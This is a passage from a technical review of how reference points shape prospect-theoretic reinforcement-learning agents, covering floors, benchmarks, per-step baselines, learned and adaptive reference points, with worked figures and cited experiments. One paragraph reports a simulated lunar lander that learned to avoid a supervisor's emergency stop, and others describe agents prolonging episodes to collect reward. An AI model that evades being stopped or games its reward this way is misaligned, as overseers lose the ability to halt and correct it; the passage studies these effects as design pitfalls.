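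A small setback need not have this effect. Barberis and Xiong, whom Kőszegi and Rabin cite, pointed out that when people choose their own risks, their losses are usually smaller than their gains. A loss then leaves them close to the reference point, where loss aversion is strongest. Likewise, after a first round that paid 40, the two-round agent still needs a 61% chance of the prize to gamble. It accepts an even chance only if the first round paid less than about 17. The benchmark fails after large shortfalls, so its safety depends on how often they happen.

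### An outside policy's average

So far the benchmark has been a fixed number, but a designer has to decide which policy's average return it represents. It could be the average return of a policy other than the agent's, such as traffic signals that run on a fixed timer. The benchmark then stays the same when the agent's own performance changes.

If the agent becomes much better than the outside policy, its returns almost never fall below the benchmark. Suppose the policy averages 100, while the agent's returns average 150 and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15. The agent falls below the benchmark in only about 1 episode in 2,300. It also loses most of the caution that loss aversion gave it, because few of its choices can end in a loss.

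Early in training, the same benchmark can instead encourage gambling. If an agent's returns lie between 0 and 100, setting r = 100 makes almost every return a loss, so the agent may learn to prefer erratic policies before it has learned to do the task well. A designer could avoid this by starting r at a floor and raising it only when the agent can reliably beat the new level.

A small change in the reference point can turn risk aversion into risk seeking. Kőszegi and Rabin calculated how people with different expectations would value an even chance of $999,900 or $1,000,100, using a value function with α = 0.5 and λ = 3 together with ordinary utility from wealth. Someone who had expected exactly $1,000,000 would pay about $9 to avoid the risk, while someone who had expected $1,000,100 would want about $33 more than the gamble's average payoff to give it up.

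### The agent's own average

The other choice is the agent's own expected return, which rises as the agent improves. An agent that averages 150 then counts a return of 120 as a loss of 30, whereas an outside benchmark of 100 would make it a gain of 20. However much the agent improves, some of its returns will still count as losses unless they stop varying.

People's targets seem to move with their expectations. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) suggest that a taxi driver who usually makes around $200 a day probably has a target close to $200, and one who usually makes $300 has a target of $300. They define the reference point as the beliefs a person held in the recent past about the probability of each possible outcome, so it is a whole distribution. Someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and receives $50 sees a gain of $50 compared with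 $0 and a loss of $50 compared with $100, and averages the two comparisons.

Kőszegi and Rabin also require the beliefs to be correct. In what they call a personal equilibrium, a person expects to follow a certain plan and, given that expectation, wants to follow it. The reference point changes with a delay, so a person who learns five minutes in advance that a long-expected $100 is not coming still feels its absence as a loss. The two-round agent similarly keeps its benchmark of 100 after a bad first round. Beggs (2021), in *Reference Points and Learning*, replaces correct beliefs with estimates that an agent learns from experience, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works.

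An agent behaves differently when its reference point is the whole distribution of expected outcomes rather than the mean. In the million-dollar example, a person who had expected any amount between $999,000 and $1,001,000 with equal probability would pay only $0.27 to avoid the gamble. The mean is still $1,000,000, but a change of $100 rarely turns a gain into a loss. Someone who already expects a lot of risk is therefore almost neutral toward a small additional risk.

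An agent that compares each policy with that policy's own average also has no reason to earn more. A sure 1 and a sure 1,000 each equal their own average, so both score zero. Baillon and colleagues point out the same problem when the reference point is the gamble's whole distribution. When the reference point is the mean, a gamble that passes the odds condition's threshold scores above zero, so the standard agent would even choose a 99.99% chance of 1,000, with nothing otherwise, over a sure million.

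Kőszegi and Rabin avoid the first problem by adding the ordinary value of the outcome to the value of the gain or loss. A designer could add the average return to the agent's objective in the same way, but the agent may still refuse a free chance of winning. Suppose the two parts have equal weight, α = 1 and λ = 2.25, and someone offers a 10% chance of 100 at no cost. The average return rises by 10, and the possible gain of 90 adds 9. But the agent now expects 10, so there is a 90% chance of a loss of 10, which subtracts 20.25. The total is −1.25, so the agent refuses. With these values, it would refuse any free chance of a prize if the probability of winning were below 20%. Kőszegi and Rabin derive the same effect for people who commit to a choice long before its outcome, and compare it to a prisoner who is worse off for having a slim hope of release.

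This happens because the choice changes the reference point. If the agent treats r as fixed while it chooses and updates r only afterwards, it always prefers a larger sure amount and never refuses a chance of gain that carries no risk of loss. This is the safer way to use the agent's own average as the reference point, although r still rises, with a delay, as the agent improves.

Loss aversion can disappear under another definition of the reference point. In *Loss Aversion with a State-Dependent Reference Point* (2011), the expected outcome can differ from one state of the world to another. If the agent chooses the reference point freely, its best plan is the same as without loss aversion, because it can expect exactly what the plan will deliver in each state. *How Endogenization of the Reference Point Affects Loss Aversion* studies investors who set only part of their reference point themselves,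 and finds that they behave as if their reference point were fixed and their loss aversion were weaker. An agent with some control over its reference point may therefore lose some of the caution that the reference point was meant to provide.

Few people seem to judge a gamble against its own average. In Baillon and colleagues' experiment, this rule best described about 6% of subjects, and a rule that uses the gamble's full distribution as the reference point best described about 20%. Subjects who chose a plainly worse option at least once were more likely than the others to use one of these two rules. These results weaken the argument for using a gamble's average as the reference point in an agent meant to reproduce human choices.

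### Where a benchmark is the better choice

A benchmark works best when an outside policy already performs well and the agent can nearly match it by playing safe. The designer's main concern is then that the new agent should do no worse, and setting r to the old policy's average return expresses that concern directly. Unlike an agent whose reference point is a distant floor, this agent risks a result it could get for certain only if the gamble's expected return is much higher. A benchmark also needs no bound on the worst return, so it can be used in tasks where no floor exists.

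The agent's preference for risking rare large losses is most dangerous without a bound, and an estimate of the average can miss those losses. If the old policy gains 1 in 9,999 of every 10,000 episodes and loses 9,999 in the other one, its true average is zero. A test of 1,000 episodes would probably miss the loss and give an average of 1.

A straight value function, already an option for a designer who cannot trust any floor, removes this preference too. With α = 1 and λ above 1, the agent refuses every fair gamble around r, however rare the loss. In the two-round example, it still needs a 69% chance of the prize to gamble after a first round of 50. After a first round of 0 it needs 50%, so it no longer accepts unfavorable odds when it is far behind, but it is not cautious there either.

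## A baseline for every time step

With a floor or an expected-value benchmark, the agent applies its value function once, to the whole return. A designer can instead subtract a baseline b from the reward at each time step, apply the value function to each difference and add up the results. Let u(z) be the value function with its reference point at zero. With rewards R₁ to R_T over T steps, the two objectives are

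```
return-level:   E[ u(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T − r) ]
per-step:       E[ u(R₁ − b) ] + E[ u(R₂ − b) ] + … + E[ u(R_T − b) ]
```

If b is no higher than the lowest reward possible on any single step, every reward minus b is zero or positive, and the agent never enters the convex loss region. The proof for a guaranteed floor then applies to each time step separately. The agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average when the two options differ only in the current reward.

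The per-step form also stops past losses from affecting later choices. In the earlier example with one step left, the return-level agent with r = 0 accepted an even bet of 5 when its return so far was −5. A per-step agent with b = 0 and the standard parameters values the bet at about −2.6 and declining it at 0, so it declines. It does so whether its return so far is −5 or +5, because the value of the earlier rewards is already fixed.

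A per-step agent can still gamble within a step if its baseline b is too high, and it then repeats the mistake at every step. Suppose the prospect-theoretic agent of Lepel and Barakat faces their loss bandit ten times, each time choosing between a sure loss of 2 and an even chance of losing 5 or nothing. With a per-step baseline of b = 0, it values ten gambles at −32.8 and ten sure losses at −37.9, so it gambles every time and loses 25 on average instead of 20. An agent that instead compares its total return with a reference point of r = 0 values ten gambles at −17.0 and ten sure losses at −15.1, so it prefers the sure losses. Good and bad luck partly cancel over ten rounds, so there is less to gain from gambling. Setting b = −5 makes the per-step agent choose the sure losses too.

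For the same reason, a per-step agent is much more cautious about repeated small risks. Over 100 rounds that each offer an even chance of 0 or 100, a per-step agent with b = 0 and the standard parameters would give up about 4.5 per round to avoid the risk, or 450 in all. A return-level agent with its floor at 0 would give up only about 3 in all, because the total is already fairly predictable. If a low floor makes the agent too close to risk-neutral, a designer can get more caution from a per-step baseline, but much of that caution is wasted if only the total matters.

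### Why the per-step form is easier to train

The per-step objective is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which u(R − b) replaces the reward. The agent can use dynamic programming, which solves a long task by working backwards from its end. If V(s) is the most value the agent can expect from state s onwards, and s′ is the next state, then

```
V(s) = the highest average, over the available actions, of  u(R − b) + V(s′)
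```

This is a Bellman equation. It lets the agent choose well by looking at its current state and, if the episode has a deadline, the time left.

The return-level objective has no such equation, as Lepel and Barakat point out, because valuing the total reward is not the same as valuing each reward and adding the results. If the agent uses true probabilities, a designer can create one by including the reward so far in the state. That enlarges the problem, since after 200 steps with rewards of −1, 0 or 1, each state can have 401 versions, one for each possible total.

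Probability weighting makes the return-level problem even harder. Lepel and Barakat prove that the best policy may have to choose actions at random, which an agent using true probabilities never needs to do. They also discuss Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), who showed that an agent using true probabilities can always ignore the reward so far only if its utility function is a straight line or an exponential. Lepel and Barakat found that even some exponential functions lose this property when the agent weights probabilities. Their algorithm avoids the Bellman equation by adjusting the policy directly from the returns of complete episodes.

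### What a sum over steps ignores

The per-step sum depends only on the distribution of each step's reward, so it ignores how rewards at different steps are related. Compare two ten-step tasks:

- **Scattered failures:** each step independently pays 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise.
- **Clustered failures:** all ten steps pay 0 with probability 0.1, and all ten pay 10 otherwise.

Both tasks give an average total reward of 90. With b = 0, each step is worth 0.9 × 10^0.88, or about 6.8, so the agent values each task at 68.3. Yet the chance of ending with nothing is 10% in the clustered task and one in ten billion in the scattered task.

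A return-level agent slightly prefers scattered failures. With r = 0 and the standard parameters, its certainty equivalents are 89.9 for the scattered task and 88.7 for the clustered one. It would give up only about 1.2 in return to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. If a total of zero would be a disaster, the designer needs a stronger penalty for that outcome than applying the value function to the return provides.

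The per-step form also makes the timing of rewards matter even when nothing is uncertain. With b = 0, a single payment of 10 has a value of 7.6, while ten payments of 0.75 have a total value of 7.8, so the agent chooses the instalments and gives up a quarter of the money. It also prefers concentrated losses, and would accept one loss of 13 rather than ten losses of 1. Lowering b to the lowest reward removes the preference for concentrated losses, but the agent still prefers evenly spread rewards.

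### A plain sum or a nested value?

Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, set out to minimize a sum of prospect-theoretic costs, one for each step, with zero cost as the reference point. Their definition of the value of an action is a plain sum, but the equations they use for learning are nested. If ρ stands for the full prospect-theoretic valuation, including probability weighting, and γ for a discount factor that shrinks future amounts, the two forms are

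```
plain sum:   ρ(cost now) + γ × (average value of what follows)
nested:      ρ(cost now + γ × value of what follows)
```

The two would be equal if adding a fixed amount to every outcome always raised ρ by that same amount. Ramasubramanian and colleagues note that ρ lacks this property, so the forms are different objectives. The nested form appears in their convergence proof and in both of their learning algorithms. (There is a further difference between these. The operator in the proof averages over possible next states before applying ρ, while the algorithms apply ρ to a sample of next states, so only the algorithms distort the chances of reaching each one.)

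The choice between the plain sum and the nested form matters even in the grids used to test the algorithms, where the cost depends only on the agent's location. Under the plain sum, each cost is certain once the agent is in a given square, so probability weighting would have no effect. The algorithms use the nested form, in which the agent can exaggerate the chance of slipping into an obstacle on its next move.

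Nesting also compresses distant rewards, because the agent applies the value function again at every step on the way to them. For a reward-maximizing agent with b = 0, α = 0.88, true probabilities and no discounting, a sure reward of 100 has a value of 57.5 under the plain sum, whenever it arrives. Under the nested form, its value is 57.5 if it arrives at the first step but only 3.6 if it arrives at the tenth. The curvature is meant to represent attitudes to risk, but nesting causes it to make the agent shortsighted as well.

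In return, a nested agent can react to clustering. If the first payment in the clustered task reveals whether the other nine will fail, this agent values the scattered task at about 18.3 and the clustered one at about 17.8. The condition on b still works, because if every reward is at least b, the value of the last step is zero or more, and each earlier step adds a non-negative amount before the agent applies the value function again. With a higher b, one bad step may not count as a loss, since a good future can outweigh it.

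The convergence proof does not cover the standard value function. The proof requires that a small change in an outcome never produce a larger change in its value, but near the reference point, a change of 0.01 in the outcome changes the value by about 0.017. This does not affect the grids, where every cost is at least 1.

### When positive rewards make the agent stall

Lowering the baseline b by c has the same effect as adding c to every reward. The total added grows with the length of the episode, so an agent that can prolong the episode has a reason to do so.

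Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for each step until it completes its task. It can finish in 3 steps or wander until the time limit of 100 steps. The designer adds 2 to every reward to make them all positive, so the robot now gets 1 for each step instead of −1.

| Rewards | Finish in 3 steps | Wander for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original, −1 per step | −3 | −100 |
| Add 2 to each step taken | 3 | 100 |
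| Add 2 to all 100 steps, used or not | 197 | 100 |

In the second row, even a risk-neutral agent no longer has an incentive to finish. The per-step prospect-theoretic agent has the same problem with b = −2, since it values each step at u(1) = 1. Even with a bonus of 50 for finishing, it would do best to wander for 99 steps and collect the bonus on the last step.

Setting b at exactly the lowest reward, −1, gives each step a value of zero, so the agent has no reason to stall or to finish. Leaving b at 0 makes every step a loss, so the agent will try to end the episode as soon as possible, even by crashing if a crash ends it without a penalty.

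The problem goes away if the episode is treated as always lasting 100 steps, as in the third row, with the unused steps earning the original reward of 0 plus the constant. For the prospect-theoretic agent with b = −2, finishing early then has a value of about 182, while wandering has a value of 100. A per-step baseline at the floor is therefore safe only if the episode's length is fixed or the designer gives a value to the time after it ends.

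Some engineers add the constant because they want long episodes. *HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, includes a fixed positive reward at each step to discourage the robot from ending an episode early, such as by falling. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of this incentive in a framework where breaking a limit can end the stream of rewards. Adding a constant κ to each reward adds exactly κ times the probability that the agent is still running at a randomly chosen time. Rewriting an effort penalty f as a reward of 1 − f therefore rewards the agent for surviving. This suited their simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, which had to keep walking.

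*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) considers how to reward an agent that controls a patient's ventilator. Giving the agent an end-of-treatment reward at every step would normally lead it to prefer longer treatment. The study's reward for days off the ventilator avoids this because it shrinks to zero as treatment approaches the maximum length. Its reward for survival does not shrink this way, so it is unsuitable for use at every step.

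### Experiments with stalling and quitting

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed how the sign of the reward alone can determine what an agent learns. It studied imitation learning, in which a second program, the discriminator, classifies actions as the agent's or an expert's, and the agent earns reward when the discriminator misclassifies its actions as the expert's. One common formula always gives a positive reward, and another always gives a negative one.

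In their smallest example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. Under the positive formula, the first move earns about 0.3, the move to the goal about 0.477, and a move from state 2 back to state 1 almost nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, copying the expert gives a total reward of about 0.77. Going back once and repeating the first move before finishing gives about 1.06, so the agent has reason to loop.

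They then tested the positive formula on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to keep moving without falling. They used an untrained discriminator that gave the same output for every action, so the agent received a constant positive reward and no information about the expert. The agent still scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task may therefore be a poor measure of what the agent has learned from the expert.

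The same formula failed when a simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the agent did not learn to imitate the experts. It succeeded after Kostrikov and colleagues let it learn a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode, which removed the automatic advantage of prolonging the episode.

This remedy has limits when an episode can end in several ways. According to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), if much of the agent's expected reward comes from having finished, it may fail to distinguish completing the task from ending the episode some other way. In the paper's experiments, the always-negative formula also failed in an environment with several possible endings.

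If the constant c is known, the designer can calculate the correction. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) add c to every reward except the last, which gets c/(1 − γ) instead. This last addition is the discounted value of receiving c forever, so every policy gains the same total however long its episode lasts. With c = 2 and γ = 0.99, it is 200. In a prospect-theoretic agent, the designer should make this correction after applying the value function, which would otherwise shrink it.

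The correction can go wrong if the training program treats a time limit as a real ending. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a grid in episodes of at most 250 steps, with a reward of −1 per step. Cancelling that penalty added about 20 to the final reward, even when the episode ended because time ran out. In some runs, the agent learned to return to the place where an earlier episode had stopped and never reached the goal within the training budget.

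Ending an episode can also change an agent's behavior even when the designer adds no reward. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander under a supervisor who could trigger an emergency stop. As a check, they set the added reward to zero for every step, including those that triggered a stop, which should have left the lander's existing policy unchanged. But the training program treated each stop as the end of all future reward, so the lander learned to avoid being stopped, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. They solved this by treating a stop as a break in the recording, so that the agent still counted the estimated value of the next state.

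### Exploration also changes

Adding a constant to every reward can affect learning even when episodes have a fixed length. Many agents store a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow it, and a neural network usually starts with these estimates near zero. Raising every reward therefore makes untried actions look worse than they are, so the agent tends to repeat actions it has already tried, while lowering every reward makes untried actions look better and leads the agent to explore.

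*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) showed that shifting the rewards is equivalent to changing these starting estimates. A positive shift helped agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded data, where untested actions are risky, and a negative shift hurt them. A shift of −0.5 improved exploration for agents that gathered their own data in a car-control task and four maze-like tasks. Each comparison used ten training runs.

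They also argued that a shift leaves the best policy unchanged because it adds c/(1 − γ) to every true Q-value. Müller and Kudenko pointed out that this fails when episodes can end, unless the designer corrects the final reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an agent that learns its own reward adjustments may not make this correction, so the designer has to impose it.

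A more recent experiment shows that a shift can have a large effect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to adjust a search program while it ran. The reward at each step was the improvement in the solution minus the number of candidate solutions tested, and an episode ended when the program found the best solution or ran out of time. They trained each version ten times. On the largest problem, the average number of tests, divided by problem size, was 8.6 without a shift, 8.5 with a shift of +5 and 6.1 with a shift of −5. The best known policy needed 5.75. Negative shifts worked better than positive ones at all four problem sizes.

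Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to exploration, and the agent did try more varied policies after a negative shift. But in a task that ends on success, a negative shift also increases the penalty for each extra step. Both effects could contribute to the improvement, and the experiment does not separate them.

Lowering b to keep every step in the gain domain is a positive shift, and may make the agent explore too little. Raising the initial Q-values can offset this. For a risk-neutral agent with γ = 0.99 in a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward requires raising the initial Q-values by 100. This is simple when the agent stores its Q-values in a table, but harder with a neural network, where training on one state can change the Q-values for others.

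## Reference points that the agent learns or updates

In most of the methods described so far, the designer chooses the reference point. Some agents form their own from their estimates of future reward or from the rewards they have recently received. The designer then controls how the reference point changes but does not directly set its value.

### The value estimate as a reference point

In ordinary Q-learning, the agent corrects its Q-value for each action it takes by a fraction of the TD error. Risk-sensitive Q-learning first applies the value function to the TD error. Mihatsch and Neuneier published a version in 2002 whose value function consists of two straight lines. Shen, Tobia and colleagues extended it to curved functions, including the S-shaped one, in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2014).

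Let u again be the value function with its reference point at zero, and let η be the learning rate. Each step then works as follows:

1. The agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward R and arrives in state s′.
2. It calculates the TD error, δ = R + γ × (highest Q-value in s′) − Q(s, a).
3. It adds η × u(δ) to Q(s, a).

A TD error of zero means the outcome matched the agent's estimate, so the agent's current estimate is its reference point. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) explains habituation this way. A repeated reward becomes part of the estimate and stops causing a reaction, and removing it then produces a negative TD error.

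The estimate settles when the upward and downward corrections cancel on average. If X is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the final estimate m satisfies

```
E[ u(X − m) ] = 0
```

Shen and colleagues allow the number on the right, which they call the acceptance level, to be nonzero, but they used zero in their experiment.

Suppose an action gives a 10% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing, and the episode then ends. With the standard parameters, the condition becomes

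```
0.1 × (100 − m)^0.88  =  2.25 × 0.9 × m^0.88
```

which gives m ≈ 3.2. An agent with a fixed reference point of 0 has a certainty equivalent of about 7.3 for the same gamble.

Beggs shows that m is a generalized certainty equivalent, and explains the two figures as a buying price and a selling price. If the agent pays m for the gamble, every outcome falls by m, and the possible gains and losses balance. So 3.2 is the most the agent would pay for the gamble, and 7.3 is the least it would sell the gamble for if it already counted it as a gain.

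For an even chance of 0 or 100, m is about 28.5. The figure is the same under MaxMin, where the agent also measures the gamble from the sure amount it could have instead.

### Adding a constant does not change the choice

Suppose the designer adds k to every outcome, hoping to lift them all above the reference point. If m was the agent's estimate before, then m + k is its estimate afterwards, since

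```
E[ u((X + k) − (m + k)) ]  =  E[ u(X − m) ]  =  0
```

The value function always rises, so only one estimate satisfies the condition. Adding the same amount to every outcome raises the estimate by that amount, a property called translation invariance. For example, if a gamble has a 10% chance of 100 and otherwise gives 0, the agent learns a value of 3.2. Adding 1,000 to both outcomes raises that value to 1,003.2. The value of every other option also rises by 1,000, so the agent's choice stays the same.

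Shifting the value function instead does not help. If the designer replaces u(δ) with u(δ + 1000), the agent's estimates rise until the extra 1,000 no longer affects which action it prefers. In a task with many steps, the shift amounts to adding 1,000 to every reward, which also gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

A learned reference point therefore makes the floor ineffective, but it also prevents the gambling in the loss bandit that the floor was meant to stop. With α = 0.6 and λ = 2.5, the agent learns a value of −2 for the sure loss and about −4.1 for the gamble, so it takes the sure loss. In the gain bandit, it learns 2 for the sure gain and about 0.9 for the gamble, which is exactly 5 more than the gamble's value in the loss bandit. It chooses the sure option in both bandits, unlike the agent in Lepel and Barakat's experiment, whose reference point stayed at 0.

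An agent with a learned reference point also stays cautious after a bad start. In the earlier two-round task, the agent with a benchmark of 100 would give up a sure 50 for a 46% chance of 100 after receiving 0 in the first round. The agent with a learned reference point needs a 69% chance whatever its first-round reward, because its estimate for the second round doesn't include earlier rewards.

Translation invariance also keeps nesting from shrinking distant rewards, which happens with Ramasubramanian and colleagues' valuation because it lacks this property. Under risk-sensitive Q-learning without discounting, a sure reward of 100 is still worth 100 even if it arrives at the tenth step.

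But the caution can be excessive if only the total matters. Over 100 independent rounds that each offer an even chance of 0 or 100, the agent learns a total value of about 2,850, although the average total is 5,000. An agent that compares the total with a floor of 0 would give up only about 3 to avoid the same risk.

### Rare large losses remain attractive

Because gains and losses balance at m, the agent cannot settle in a state where every outcome counts as a loss, but this balance does not make it averse to every gamble. For a gamble with two outcomes, m is above the average whenever the odds of the better outcome exceed the threshold from the odds condition.

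With the standard parameters, the agent treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10,000 as equivalent to a sure loss of about 0.72, even though the average loss is 1. With α = 0.6 and λ = 2.5, it treats a 1% chance of losing 100, which also has an average loss of 1, as equivalent to a sure loss of only 0.22, so it would refuse to pay 0.25 for full insurance.

Shen and colleagues describe this effect as a distortion of probability. They measure how far the learned value lies along the range from the worse outcome to the better one, and treat that fraction as the agent's subjective probability of the better outcome. For the 10% chance of 100, the subjective probability is 3.2%. In their example of an S-shaped function, agents underestimate low probabilities and overestimate high ones.

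People usually do the opposite when choosing among gains. To reproduce the human pattern, Shen and colleagues used a function that is convex for positive TD errors and concave for negative ones, the reverse of the prospect-theory curve. Applying the prospect-theory curve to TD errors therefore does not reproduce all of the theory. It makes long shots less attractive to the agent, but it also makes rare disasters seem less serious.

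Mihatsch and Neuneier's straight-line version avoids this. If losses count λ times as much as gains and there is no curvature, the condition for m becomes

```
average outcome − m  =  (λ − 1) × (average shortfall below m)
```

where outcomes above m contribute a shortfall of zero. When λ is above 1, the right-hand side is positive for any gamble that varies, so m is always below the average. With λ = 2.25, the agent treats the 1% chance of losing 100 as a sure loss of about 2.2. A designer who doesn't need to reproduce human risk-seeking can therefore combine a learned reference point with straight lines and get an agent that avoids every fair gamble, at any level of reward.

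### Before the estimates settle

These results describe the agent after it has finished learning, and its early choices can be quite different. Suppose both Q-values in the loss bandit start at 0, with α = 0.6, λ = 2.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. The first correction lowers the estimate for the sure loss by 0.38, but the estimate for the gamble by only 0.33 on average. The gamble looks better at first for the same reason that it attracts an agent with a fixed reference point of 0. It can also look better later if conditions suddenly get worse and the old estimates are too high.

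Learning is guaranteed to converge only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks neither too quickly nor too slowly. The proofs by Beggs and by Shen and colleagues also require the slope of the value function to stay between two positive limits. The standard curve violates this condition because it becomes infinitely steep at the reference point and ever flatter far from it. At α = 0.6, it turns a TD error of 0.001 into about 0.016, so the agent makes disproportionately large corrections when its estimate is almost right.

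Shen and colleagues replace the curve with a straight line very close to zero, and replace its far ends with straight lines when it becomes too flat or too steep there. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, change the curve itself. For a gain or loss of size z, they replace z^α with

```
(z + ε)^α − ε^α
```

where ε is a small positive number. With α = 0.88 and ε = 0.01, the slope just above the reference point is about 1.5 instead of infinite. If the rewards have a limit, Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that learning converges within a bounded range of Q-values. The new curve is still concave for gains and convex for losses, so it makes the learning more reliable without removing the agent's attraction to rare losses.

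### A test with human investors

Shen and colleagues tested whether people learn in this way. They asked 30 healthy young adults to play stockbrokers for 80 rounds. Three times in each round, participants invested 0, 1, 2 or 3 euros in a fictitious stock. The size of an investment also determined which stock came next, so a round could follow four different paths. The path for consistently high investments earned 90 on average (standard deviation 14.9), while the path for consistently low investments lost 9.75 (standard deviation 6.9).

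Seventeen participants mainly followed the most profitable path, six mainly followed the cautious one that lost money, and seven showed no clear preference. Standard Q-learning could not explain the choices of the last two groups.

The researchers fitted three models to each person's choices. The first was standard Q-learning. The second applied an S-shaped or similar function to each reward, the per-step form with a baseline of 0. The third applied the function to the TD error, which makes the reference point learned. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters and is lower for better models. The per-step model scored 23.10 lower than standard Q-learning, and the model with the learned reference point scored 500.14 lower.

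For most participants, the best-fitting curve was concave for positive TD errors and convex for negative ones. Brain scans gave some further support, since the third model's Q-values tracked activity in several brain regions, while those from standard Q-learning did not predict activity anywhere, even at a lenient statistical threshold.

This is good evidence that participants judged rewards against what they had learned to expect, rather than against zero. But the comparison included only one fixed baseline, and another might have narrowed the gap. The cautious participants also missed the most profitable path, which shows that human-like learning can reduce reward.

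### A running average of recent rewards

An agent can also use a simpler reference point, which moves a fraction η of the way toward each new reward x:

```
r ← r + η(x − r)
```

The agent applies the value function to x − r at each step, so r is a moving per-step baseline. If η = 0.1, r starts at 0 and the agent receives a steady reward of 10, r is 4.7 after six steps and 5.2 after seven. A reward of 5 would therefore be a small gain after six steps but a loss after seven.

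Now suppose r has reached 10 when conditions get worse, and at each step the agent can choose between a sure 5 and an even chance of 10 or 0. If it considers only the current step, the standard agent gambles while r is above about 8.3. The table shows how the update rate affects r's rise and later fall, assuming rewards after the change equal their average of 5.

| Update rate η | Steady rewards of 10 before a 5 counts as a loss | Steps after the change before gambling stops |
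|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 41 |

A reference point that updates slowly protects the agent for longer while rewards are rising, but makes it gamble for longer after a lasting fall. Updating quickly shortens the gambling but turns almost every decline into a loss.

Some streams of rewards never fall below such an average. A reward counts as a loss exactly when it lowers the average r, so these are the streams in which r never falls. They include any stream that starts at or above r and never decreases. A temporary dip is also not a loss if the reward stays above r, as with a single 5 after six steps at 10.

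But if rewards have an upper limit, these streams must eventually settle near a constant. Each update raises r by η times the gap between the reward and r, so the gaps add up to the total rise in r divided by η. If r starts at 0, rewards never exceed 10 and η is 0.1, the gaps can total at most 100, however long the task lasts, so they must shrink toward zero. In a task whose rewards keep fluctuating, a running average will therefore put the agent in the loss domain repeatedly.

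### What studies of adaptive aspirations found

Economists and psychologists often call this kind of reference point an aspiration level. In some of their models, an agent that remains risk-seeking below its aspiration still ends up making good choices. DellaVigna and LiCalzi (2001), in *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world*, studied an agent that picks the gamble most likely to meet its target, which is centered on the average of all its past outcomes.

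Suppose this agent has a precise target and can choose among three gambles, each with normally distributed outcomes:

| Gamble | Average | Standard deviation | The agent chooses it if its target is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | below about 9.8 |
| B | 12 | 10 | between about 9.8 and 15.5 |
| C | 5 | 30 | above 15.5 |

With a low target, the agent chooses the safe option, A, and its average outcome rises toward 10. Once the target passes 9.8, the agent switches to B. With a very high target, it chooses the long shot, C, but C's poor results lower the target. The agent eventually settles on B, the gamble with the highest average outcome. DellaVigna and LiCalzi emphasize that the agent's attitude to risk never changes. Its choices become risk-neutral because its target moves to the right level.

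The result requires every gamble to have a symmetric distribution, so it doesn't cover a gamble that usually gains a little and rarely loses a lot. An agent that considers only its chance of meeting a target ignores how large such a loss would be.

Learning can also fail to reach the best choice in simpler settings. *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (Börgers and Sarin, 2000) models an agent that repeats an action more often if its payoff exceeds the agent's aspiration and less often if it falls short. Adjusting the aspiration can help, because an aspiration that is too high leaves the agent dissatisfied with even the best action. But the adjustment also leads to lasting probability matching, in which the agent chooses each action roughly in proportion to how often it succeeds. If one of two actions pays 1 on 70% of occasions and the other pays 1 on the remaining 30%,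 always choosing the first earns 0.70 on average, while matching earns 0.58.

In several models of interacting players, slowly adjusting aspirations lead to better outcomes. Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) studied two players who repeat a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A player may change its action only when its payoff falls below its aspiration. If aspirations adjust slowly enough and random shocks to them are rare, both players end up cooperating most of the time.

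*The emergence of segregation* (2020) found a similar limit in a coordination model. When aspirations started low enough, update rates below 0.005 made little difference, while rates between 0.005 and 0.5 destroyed coordination. Another simulation study, *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (2010), concluded that the aspiration level must adapt at a low to intermediate rate.

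These studies measure cooperation and coordination, so they provide little evidence about whether slow updating prevents risky choices. In the single-agent example above, slow updating made the gambling last ten times as long.

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) tests prospect-theoretic agents more directly. The agents used the standard parameters and one of three reference points: a running average of their own payoffs, a running average of their opponent's payoffs, or an estimate based on what they expected to earn. The running averages started at 0 and had an update rate of 0.05. Each run lasted 50,000 steps.

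In the Prisoner's Dilemma, most pairs learned to defect under all three rules. This is a weak test of the reference point, because defection earns a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, and no increasing value function can reverse that within a single round. However, one learning agent cooperated about 10% of the time when it used its opponent's payoffs as the reference point. Waldner and colleagues could not explain this, although they noted that the opponent's higher payoffs had raised the agent's reference point. A pair of learning agents also departed from defection in a repeated version of the game.

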